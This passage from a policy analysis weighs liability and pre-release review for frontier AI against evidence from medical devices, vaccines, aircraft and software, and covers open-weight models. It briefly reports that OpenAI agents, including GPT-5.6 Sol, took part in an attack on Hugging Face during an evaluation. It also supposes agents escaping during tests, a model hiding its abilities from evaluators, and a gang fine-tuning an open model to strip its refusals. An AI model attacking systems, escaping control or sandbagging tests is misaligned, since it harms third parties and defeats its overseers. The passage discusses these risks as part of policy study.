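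That prediction was too pessimistic, since both models were available to the public within about two weeks. His criticism of the missing standard has held up better. Developers can't plan around a delay that ends when officials feel comfortable, as they could with a fixed 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process after their delays. A statute with a fixed deadline would address this complaint, even if it made developers wait longer than 13 days.

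Ball also worries about who gets a model first. If the government chooses the customers, powerful companies and the government itself will have the best AI while everyone else goes without. A two-week preview is too short to change anyone's power much, but previews of many months could give the chosen companies a lasting advantage over competitors the government left out.

### Risks inside the company

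GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face (case C), had just finished its 13-day preview. The government's control over OpenAI's customers did not affect what OpenAI's own agents were doing.

Longer waits could even increase this kind of risk, because agents might escape during each extra week of tests with the safeguards turned off. Suppose the chance of an escape is half a per cent a week. Four more weeks would add about 2 percentage points to the total chance. If an escape did $100 million of damage, the expected harm from those weeks would be $2 million, far less than the $1.6 billion net gain in the earlier example. If an escape did $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and the wait would do more harm than good.

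Developers also use unreleased models for their own research, so one remedy is to require tests before wide internal use as well as before release. OpenAI has adopted a version of this for Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Lehane writes that before more of the company could use Astra, it had to pass an evaluation of whether it acts as its developers intend, and that OpenAI now monitors everything the model does. This approach would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from an evaluation.

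Ball would regulate the company instead of each model. He notes that developers make many models and that future ones may change every day or differ for every user, so a waiting period before each release may stop making sense. He proposes that expert private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Auditors who are always present could examine internal use that a pre-release review does not cover. Ball concedes that this is a weak test if the plan is weak, but replies that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good plans.

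### Rivals abroad and the short life of a model

A waiting period in one country does not delay a company in another. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable, so anyone could have used it for that task while Fable was suspended. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, and he warns against rules that drive innovation overseas.

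The objection that waiting helps foreign rivals is weaker against a short wait before release than against a pause in training. The developer can train its next model while the current one waits, so a one-month wait gives a foreign rival an extra month of sales but no extra time for research. The lost sales still matter if they would have funded the developer's research. A country can also make foreign companies wait before selling to its customers, which protects domestic developers at home but not abroad.

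Foreign competition has a bigger effect on the defenders' head start. If a Chinese company will match an American model in four months, a one-month wait leaves American businesses three months to make repairs with the better model. A staged release would give the chosen defenders all four months. If a foreign model with the same abilities is already available, as Anthropic says was true of the bypass in June, holding back the American one achieves almost nothing. A sensible rule would therefore measure a model's danger against what people can already get elsewhere.

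Ball objects on commercial grounds that developers earn back much of the enormous cost of training in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If a model leads the market for six months, a one-month delay seems to cost its developer a sixth of the earnings from that lead.

That is true if only one company waits. If the rule delays every company by a month, it also delays the rival model that would have ended the first one's lead. Each model still has its six months in the lead, starting a month later, so the industry loses about one month of income once instead of a sixth of the income from every model. Each company must still pay for its data centres during that month, which is easier for Google than for a young company with little other revenue. This calculation fails if the rival is in a country without the rule. Developers would then lose part of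 every model's best months and would object to the wait much more strongly.

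## What liability and pre-market review did in other industries

Makers of medical devices, drugs, vaccines and small aircraft have worked for decades under liability rules, pre-market review or both. Economists have used changes in those rules to measure how companies respond. Many of these studies count patents or regulatory applications, which measure how much companies invented but not how much people benefited.

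### Liability costs and spending on research

A company that expects to pay for injuries has less money for research but more reason to look for safer designs. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, tested which effect was stronger among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. They compared each company's liability costs with its research spending as a share of sales. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised that share by 15 per cent, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4 per cent of its sales on research spent 4.6 per cent. At very high liability costs, liability lowered the share.

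The study's main weakness is that it compares different companies over the same few years. A company that launches many new products may attract more claims because its products are unfamiliar, so innovation could be raising liability costs rather than the reverse. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) concedes that causality is hard to determine and reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales.

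Comparing the same places before and after a change in the law gives better evidence. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) describe their earlier study of American states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Medical device patents fell significantly in those states compared with the others. A likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to pay for devices that prevent injuries. Similarly, a hospital liable for its AI system's mistakes would have more reason to pay for a safer model.

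Both results suggest that moderate liability encourages research. A large AI developer's liability in suits like *Raine* would probably be moderate, but a strict liability claim for a catastrophe might exceed that range.

### Whether liability reduced injuries

Viscusi doubts that product liability has made Americans safer. He cites a study in which Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that state limits on tort claims prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, or 1,200 a year across the country, not counting road accidents. But the states that passed these limits may have differed from the others in ways that also affected accidents.

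He also compared states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, and found no significant difference in a long list of risks, including chemical accidents and deaths from medical errors. This is weak evidence against Weil's plan for large punitive awards after near misses. A company that sells the same product in every state will make it equally safe in all of them, so a comparison between states could miss the effect of punitive damages on the product's design.

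Viscusi's evidence about juries is more worrying for AI developers. Chrysler had calculated that a new door latch for its minivans would cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents a vehicle, and decided the change was not worthwhile. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the company's own risk analysis to portray it as callous, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In an experiment, mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a company even though it had weighed costs and benefits using the federal car safety regulator's method.

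A frontier developer creates the same kind of document if it estimates the chance of a disaster and then releases its model. If its lawyers expect a jury to react as the jury in the Chrysler case did, they may advise staff to write less down. The FRONTIER Act and similar bills would require developers to publish risk assessments, which would limit how much they could leave unwritten but might make the assessments vaguer.

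Jurors and judges may also penalise novelty. Viscusi asked state judges which of two drugs a pharmaceutical company should sell. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 per cent of the judges chose the old one. An AI developer might likewise keep a familiar safeguard when a newer one would probably work better.

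The liability system is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that each dollar paid to the victim of a product accident requires, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted, especially where market forces and regulation are fairly strong. Those conditions only partly hold for frontier models, because the strangers harmed in cases B, C and D are not customers and no American regulator has to approve a model before its release.

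### When suppliers fear lawsuits

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each contained about five cents' worth of a polymer made by DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont because it could pay.

DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 each. To earn $61,000 from this material, DuPont would have had to supply enough of it for 1.2 million jaw joints. DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers left the market too. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers.

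Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on implants in general, using American patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because failures of those products could have reduced demand for new ones. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for other medical devices.

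The fall could still have had another cause, such as patients losing confidence in all implants. To check, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers outside the United States. The American companies' patents fell significantly relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that the shortage of materials was responsible. Patenting by the polymer makers did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

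A simple model in the same paper explains why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. A supplier can pass a small liability cost on to customers, but if the expected liability cost per unit exceeds the most any customer would pay, no price makes the sale worthwhile. The supplier could ask the implant maker to promise to cover any damages, but that promise is worth little if the company might go bankrupt, as Vitek did.

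Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries that some of them would have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents recovered over the following four to five years. The recovery fits the explanation, but Galasso and Luo present it as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect.

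### What companies do during a lawsuit

A 2024 paper looks at medical device makers that patients sued directly. It covers 45 leading companies between 1995 and 2020 and records when each applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new product. During a major lawsuit, a defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply in the product category at issue. Other companies in the category also applied less often, but their drop was smaller.

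The decline did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies kept patenting at the same rate, so they seem to have delayed products more than they abandoned research. They also filed more safety-related patents, and reports of deaths and injuries suggest that the devices they introduced during and after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones.

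These results come from leading companies that could survive years in court, so they may not apply to start-ups. The average lawsuit in the study lasted about seven years. A frontier developer that held back new chatbots for that long would miss many generations of models, so it would be more likely to change the product quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted conversations about suicide with under-18s, or to stop offering the disputed feature.

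Galasso and Luo also found that public access to reports of device problems significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept the reports on about 100 kinds of device in a database that it never disclosed, while it published those on other devices. AI developers hold most of the records of what their models do, so a liability rule would probably have more effect if a law also required them to report incidents publicly.

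### Light aircraft and vaccines

American production of small private aircraft collapsed in the 1980s. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits over planes they had sold decades before and could not practically redesign or recall. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers once an aircraft or part had passed a certain age. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes, then resumed production.

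Cessna's return suggests that liability had contributed to the collapse, but it does not show how much. Fuel prices, tax changes and a large stock of used aircraft had also reduced demand for new ones, and the economy was growing when production resumed. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less likely for the older aircraft whose makers the Act protected. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

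That explanation depends on the pilot being the person at risk. An AI user who might lose his own money could also become more careful if he could not sue the developer. A criminal in case B would not, because he does not expect to be harmed.

Vaccine makers faced many lawsuits in the 1980s, mainly over the whooping cough vaccine. Several stopped production, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the scheme before they can sue the maker. They do not have to show that anyone was careless, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, the scheme presumes that the vaccine was the cause.

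In a 2004 study cited in Galasso and Luo's implant paper, Amy Finkelstein found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policies encouraged the use of existing ones. One of the three, the 1986 scheme, protected makers from lawsuits, but the other two increased demand without changing liability, so the 2.5-fold increase does not isolate the effect of that protection.

Vaccine makers with this protection still needed FDA approval for every new vaccine, whereas AI developers with the same protection would face no comparable check in the United States. The scheme also relies on doctors agreeing about which injuries a vaccine can cause and how soon they appear. Nobody could yet write a similar list of injuries for chatbots, and in case A the dispute is often about whether the chatbot contributed to the harm at all.

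### The cost and value of approval

In a 2017 study, Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of high-risk heart device waited longer for a decision than the companies that followed. Much of the extra delay seemed to come from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted, and the delay was shorter once the agency had published guidelines. Her results concern one branch of medicine, and a longer review of a new kind of device may also catch more problems.

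The equivalent for AI would be a developer that submits the first model with a new ability and waits while officials work out how to test it. Its rivals could then pass the same tests faster. Anthropic and OpenAI complained about this kind of uncertainty in June 2026. Published tests would reduce it, but officials cannot publish a test for an ability that nobody expected.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973, in what is still the best-known estimate of the burden of drug approval, that the added requirement had deterred innovation. His comparison of the years before and after the law cannot fully separate its effect from a slowdown in drug discovery that had other causes. It also gives little idea of the value of review's rare successes, such as an FDA reviewer's keeping thalidomide, which caused severe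 birth defects in Europe, off the American market shortly before the law passed.

In the 1990s the FDA began to collect fees from drug companies, hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained more from getting drugs sooner than they lost through drugs that later proved unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data behind that finding. If the finding is right, speeding up review by adding staff is safer than doing it with a deadline alone, and a bill that gives an understaffed agency 30 days to examine a model could lead it to miss safety problems.

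Approval can also increase demand. Galasso and Luo (2024) note that Matthew Grennan and Robert Town found that stricter testing of coronary stents, which hold arteries open, encouraged doctors to adopt them by easing doubts about quality. A bank or hospital that cannot test a frontier model itself might also be more willing to buy one that a trusted body has examined.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting of AI models on the grounds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public gets them. The comparison with cars is weak, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months while the FDA can take years. One of his sources describes a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in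 Europe and Asia.

### Devices that moved to lighter review

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closest to testing whether liability can replace approval. The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. Makers of the riskiest devices, Class III, usually need clinical evidence and approval, which cost $75 million on average according to an industry survey. Class II devices usually need only a review of whether they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. In the same survey, the average cost of that review was $24 million and the delay was ten months. Most Class I devices need no review before sale.

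The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers used patents, FDA records and insurance claims to compare types that moved with similar types that did not.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140 per cent | Up 62 per cent, but uncertain |
| New companies | Up 600 per cent | Up 72 per cent |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32 per cent |
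| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change | Fewer |

The largest increase, 600 per cent, started from a low base. Before the change, a typical Class III device type attracted one new company every ten years, so the increase means seven in ten years. The figures have also changed between drafts. A summary from the Cato Institute (2023) reported a tenfold rise in new companies for the first kind of move, a 200 per cent rise for the second, and a 40 per cent fall in prices. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. The price estimate, for instance, rests on 15 device types that Rogers matched to medical procedures with the help of a language model. When human experts did the matching, the estimated fall was less than half as large.

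Surprisingly, reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers argues that makers of Class II devices could cite their FDA clearance as a defence in court, and that losing this defence when the review ended gave them more to fear from lawsuits, so they made their products safer.

Two further findings support his conclusion. Large companies, which can't easily escape a judgment through bankruptcy, increased their safety research more than small companies did, and serious injuries from their devices fell more. Safety also did not improve when the FDA freed another group of devices from review in 2015. Makers of those devices had already lost the legal defence, so the change did not increase their liability.

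In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution raises a serious problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I, so a change in who reported injuries could look like a change in safety. Rogers replies that the law on reporting serious injuries is strictly enforced and that the 2015 group showed no similar fall. He also gets a similar result when he divides injuries by the number of procedures, though that calculation covers only some of the devices. These checks make Fiedler's explanation less likely, but the manufacturers' reports from the earlier years are still missing.

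The evidence on moving devices from Class III to Class II is less reassuring. Makers kept their legal protection, and Rogers's preferred estimate is that hospitalisations rose, though it is too imprecise to be sure that they did. The FDA moved only 12 device types on its own initiative, and Fiedler notes that these differed greatly from other Class III devices.

Rogers also finds that lighter review is safer for older types of device. His estimates suggest that moving a type from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious injuries once the type has been on the market for about 30 years, or about 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data. But ChatGPT was only four years old in late 2026, and developers were still discovering new ways for models to fail. Rogers's study therefore supports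 replacing review with liability for old, well-understood products whose makers can pay, but it doesn't support relying on liability alone for a new and dangerous capability.

### Why ordinary software escaped product liability

Software makers sold most of their products under licences that disclaimed liability for defects, and courts generally enforced those terms. Customers usually lost time or money from a crash or a deleted file but were not injured, so the rule against recovering purely economic loss blocked many negligence claims. Courts also tended to treat a program as a service or as information, rather than as a product subject to strict liability. A business that lost data to a hacker could rarely prove which flaw the hacker had used.

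Manufacturers could still be held liable for software inside their machines. An Oklahoma jury, for example, held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after hearing evidence about faults in the software that controlled the car's throttle.

Software companies faced little liability, so they could release programs early and fix them after users complained. That made new software cheap and quick to produce, and anyone could share a program without buying insurance. But customers bore the losses from security flaws that the makers could have prevented. Nobody can say how much of the industry's growth depended on the light rules, because no comparable country applied strict ones to the same products.

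Aviation regulators require software makers to document how each part of a flight program meets its requirements, so that inspectors can check it. *Catastrophic Liability* claims that these rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable, but offers no data. The aviation example shows that companies can write software under strict review, but not that they can do so at the speed of the AI industry, since an aircraft's software has a narrower task than a frontier model.

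### How far the lessons carry over

An industry's experience is more useful for AI if its products resemble frontier models in the ways that make liability or review effective.

| Product | Can the maker withdraw it after sale? | Do victims know the cause? | Pattern of harm | How fast do new products replace it? | Suppliers outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical implants | Only through surgery | Often | Many separate injuries | Over years | Foreign suppliers of materials |
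| Light aircraft | Regulators can ground it | Usually, after an investigation | Separate crashes | Over decades | Few in the American market |
| Vaccines and drugs | Unused stock only | Often uncertain | Rare injuries among many users | Over years | Few, since imports need approval |
| Ordinary software | Often, through an update | Often not | Many small losses | Over months or years | Many, including volunteers |
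| Hosted frontier model | Yes, at once | In case A often, in case B less often | Many small cases, and possibly a rare large one | Within months | Foreign and open-weight developers |
| Open-weight frontier model | No | Rarely | As for hosted models | Within months, but old copies remain | The same, and anyone with a copy |

A hosted chatbot is more like ordinary software than a medical implant, because its developer can correct it for every user overnight. This makes a mistaken release easier to reverse and weakens the case for a long review, except where the harm itself is irreversible.

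The medical studies also involve injuries that doctors can trace to a specific device. Victims of attacks like those in cases C and D often cannot trace the harm to a specific AI model, so liability would influence developers less in those cases than it influenced the device makers in Rogers's data.

The liability studies measure how companies respond to frequent claims that they can estimate and mostly pay. None covers a rare disaster that kills thousands of people at once, so the studies are a fair guide to product liability suits like *Raine* but a poor one to the ARCH Act's rule for catastrophes. Nuclear power is closer in scale, but the law caps that industry's liability.

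### What the evidence predicts for AI developers

In the studies of devices, companies facing lawsuits kept patenting and paid more attention to safety. This suggests that liability would change what AI developers research more than how much they research. They would probably put more effort into age checks, filters and monitoring, since a plaintiff can point out that one of these was missing. They would have less reason to study dangers that have not yet led to a claim, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests.

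Developers may also leave some markets, as DuPont did. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because a few large suppliers serve many small companies that might go bankrupt. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from a start-up that uses its model in a therapy app, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that the app leads to a lawsuit costing the developer $40 million. The expected cost is $80,000 a year, so the developer would refuse the customer unless it could raise its price by more than half. It could still sell the same model to law firms and retailers. The start-up would lose access to the model, and its patients would lose an app that might have helped some of them.

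Congress solved the implant problem by exempting suppliers that had no part in the design. That reasoning fits cloud companies that rent out computers, and the ARCH Act exempts them from its strict liability. It fits a model's developer much less well, because the developer's training largely determines how an app built on the model replies.

Pre-market review tends to favour large, experienced companies. Rogers found that when medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, where review is lighter, the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced. For frontier models, the cost of review would matter less than the delay. A $75 million review would take less than 1 per cent of a $10 billion development budget, but 15 per cent of a $500 million one. A ten-month delay, the average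 for Class II devices, would be longer than the time many models lead the market.

Litigation obstructs new companies less than regulation does, according to the Cato Institute's summary of Rogers's earlier draft. One reason is that bankruptcy limits what small developers can lose. An insurance requirement would make liability more of a barrier, because small developers would have to pay for cover before they had earned much from a model.

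## Open-weight models under both rules

After a lawsuit or a failed test, a developer that has published its model's weights can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it, which a criminal has no reason to do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can bypass a published model's built-in safeguards by training it further. Publication therefore lengthens the period in which a developer may have to pay for harm, and makes the time before release its last chance to fix the model.

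### How long the risk lasts

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. The total expected harm is $15 million if its developer hosts it and retires it after 18 months, but $100 million if people run downloaded copies for ten years.

Old models may become less dangerous, because defenders fix the flaws those models can find and criminals move on to newer models. If the risk halved every year, the total would never exceed $20 million. But new software tools can make an old model more capable than it was at release, so a developer cannot count on the risk falling.

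The usual time limits for suing do little to protect developers, because they generally run from the injury or its discovery. Some laws therefore also set a limit that runs from the product's release. The EU's product liability directive ends most claims ten years after a product reaches the market, and the ARCH Act would make a developer liable for catastrophes only in the five years after it publishes the weights. Five years would cover half of the expected harm if the risk stayed constant over ten years, and nearly all of it if the risk halved every year.

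### When a modification breaks the chain

In case D, a gang trains a downloaded model until it stops refusing criminal requests, then uses it to break into a hospital's payroll system. If investigators manage to identify the model, the hospital argues that the developer was careless to publish it, and the developer blames the gang for modifying the model and committing the crime.

New York's highest court has decided similar disputes about machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, which then injured a worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial alteration that someone else made after the sale. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a missing overhead guard to continue, because the manufacturer might have designed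 the forklift to be used without the guard. The developer in case D would rely on *Robinson*, and the hospital would rely on *Lopez* because developers publish weights partly so that other people can change them.

The outcome should depend on what the gang added. Training that only removes refusals exposes an ability the model already had, while training on a large collection of hacking tools may create a new one. To tell the difference, an expert could remove the refusals from a copy of the original model and give that copy and the gang's version the same 100 hacking tasks. If the gang's version completed 60 and the copy completed 55, nearly all of the ability came from the developer. If the copy completed only five, most of it came from the gang.

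The developer could also argue that the gang would have used another model. If three other open models could have carried out the attack, withholding this one would probably not have saved the hospital. The argument is weakest for the first open model with a particular ability, so most of the legal risk would fall on that model's developer.

California's SB 1047 would have used numerical thresholds to decide who was responsible for a modified model. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. Under the bill's text (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have become the developer of a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least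 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have remained responsible, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy that a gang had fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove its refusals would have fallen outside the definition, although the drafters presumably meant to include it.

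Even a well-drafted spending threshold measures the effort put into modifying a model, not the danger added. A company that spent $12 million and enough computing power teaching a model Portuguese law would count as its developer. If a hacker later used that model in an attack, the dangerous ability would still have come from the original model.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to California's figure. For a model trained with 10^27, it is ten times as high, whereas California's threshold would have stayed the same until a state agency changed it. The gang would be far below either threshold.

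SB 1047 would not have helped the hospital in case D anyway, because it dealt with "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi explains that the attorney general could seek fines only if a developer's lack of reasonable care caused or materially enabled such harm. Otherwise the state could only ask for a court order.

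The bill's pre-release rules were more relevant to open weights. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its testing plan had to address changes others might make later. This is sensible because testing a model that still refuses requests reveals little about the version a gang would run, with the refusals removed. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies, so they could still have published weights.

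### Exemptions for open models

The European Union's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. It is unclear how two parts of that exemption apply to open-weight models.

It is unclear whether an open-weight model is open-source software. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that publishing the weights does not make a model open source in the traditional sense, which also requires the materials needed to study and rebuild the model. Some licences also restrict how people may use the model.

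A company may also be acting commercially when it gives a model away. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, and IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. The directive would probably exempt a university that publishes a research model but not a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, though no court has decided the question.

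In case D the exemption makes no difference, because the directive does not let a hospital claim compensation. The exemption would matter if the attack had shut down equipment and injured a patient. The developer could try to show that the model was not defective when it was published. The patient would answer that the model was defective from the start, because anyone could easily remove its safeguards.

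The AI Act gives open models less of an advantage at the frontier. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains that Article 53 exempts developers of truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of open frontier models therefore have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones.

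In the United States, the voluntary review set up under the June 2026 executive order does not cover open models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing several people briefed at the White House on 4 August, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports the same, citing people familiar with the matter. The White House does not plan to publish the text, so the exemption is known only from such accounts. The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials also told companies they were considering including open-weight models.

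Every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, and a review could stop a dangerous release only before then. Yet under the definition, an American developer that plans to publish its weights can apparently skip that review.

### Whether open models deserve lighter rules

Supporters of open models say these models increase competition. Any company with servers can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI also signed a letter supporting open weights. Lehane writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather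 than at the frontier, and that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

Low prices also strengthen Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability stops useful releases. The developer of an open model usually collects even less of the benefit than the developer of a closed one, so it would have more reason to withhold a useful model.

Some supporters add that many open developers have no revenue to pay damages with. That is true of university laboratories but not of Meta or Alibaba. Lack of revenue is also a poor reason to exempt any developer from review, because testing before release matters more when the developer cannot pay damages.

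Open weights also help outside researchers, who can examine them and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Defenders can run the model on private data, as Hugging Face did after the attack on its servers. Requiring every developer of a small research model to pay for outside tests would remove much of this benefit and add little safety. This is a reason to exempt weak models, whether open or closed, rather than all open models.

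The best argument for treating open-weight models equally or more strictly is that their publication cannot be undone. An article in Tech Policy Press says that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would gain from such a rule, but its interest does not weaken the argument about irreversibility.

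An exemption could also encourage developers to publish weights to avoid a rule. The incentive would be small for OpenAI or Anthropic, because publishing their best models would let competitors sell access to them. It would be larger for a company that earns little from hosting. If a two-month review would cost such a company $50 million and publishing the weights would cost it $20 million in lost sales, it would save $30 million by publishing. The current American review is voluntary, so no one needs to avoid it, but the incentive would arise if Congress made review compulsory only for closed models.

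Commentators also disagree about whether open models slow the whole industry. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. If Ball is right, open models reduce the money available for the most dangerous research, which some supporters of waiting periods might welcome.

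### How much time the lag gives defenders

A delay on closed models protects people only until an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

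If trusted defenders with early access to a closed model repaired 100 serious flaws a week, they would fix about 1,700 of the 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing in four months and 3,000 in seven. If the developer withheld the model from the public for a year, the last five to eight months would still delay ordinary users but do little to stop attackers, who could by then download an equivalent open-weight model.

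These gaps are averages and may not fit a particular model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open model would appear between early August and early November. If Mythos was unusually far ahead, the partners would have had longer before an open model matched it.

Delaying a closed model might also delay open ones. Some developers use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and they cannot do this without access to the larger model. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling models without permission. If distillation accounts for much of the progress of open models, a staged release to 50 partners would lengthen their lag behind closed models. It would make little difference if open developers mostly rely on their own research.

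### Developers beyond the reach of US courts

Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. A victim in Ohio would have trouble suing the developers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured by a machine in New Jersey could not sue its British manufacturer there, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A Chinese company that posted its weights on a global website could make a similar argument. The company would be easier to sue if it also sold hosted access to Americans. But even a victim who won would need to find assets to seize outside China, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments.

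A pre-release rule has the same limit. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), says the voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The EU has slightly more influence because the AI Act requires a foreign company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU to appoint a representative there, even if the weights are open.

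American law can more easily reach the companies that host Chinese models. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order would help a hospital whose data leaked through a Chinese model on an American cloud service, but not the hospital in case D, because the gang can run its copy on its own machines.

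Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. They cannot remove copies that people already have. China's government could stop the models from being published, and in July it was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

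Strict rules for American open models alone could therefore backfire. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-model development would push users around the world to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. A victim could then suffer the same attack and have nobody to sue. This objection is strong as long as Chinese open models are at least as capable as American ones. It would be much weaker against a rule for an American model whose release would give everyone access to a new dangerous capability.

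### Publishing the weights later

As a compromise, the developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights some months later. If users discover a serious danger in the meantime, the developer can still withdraw the model.

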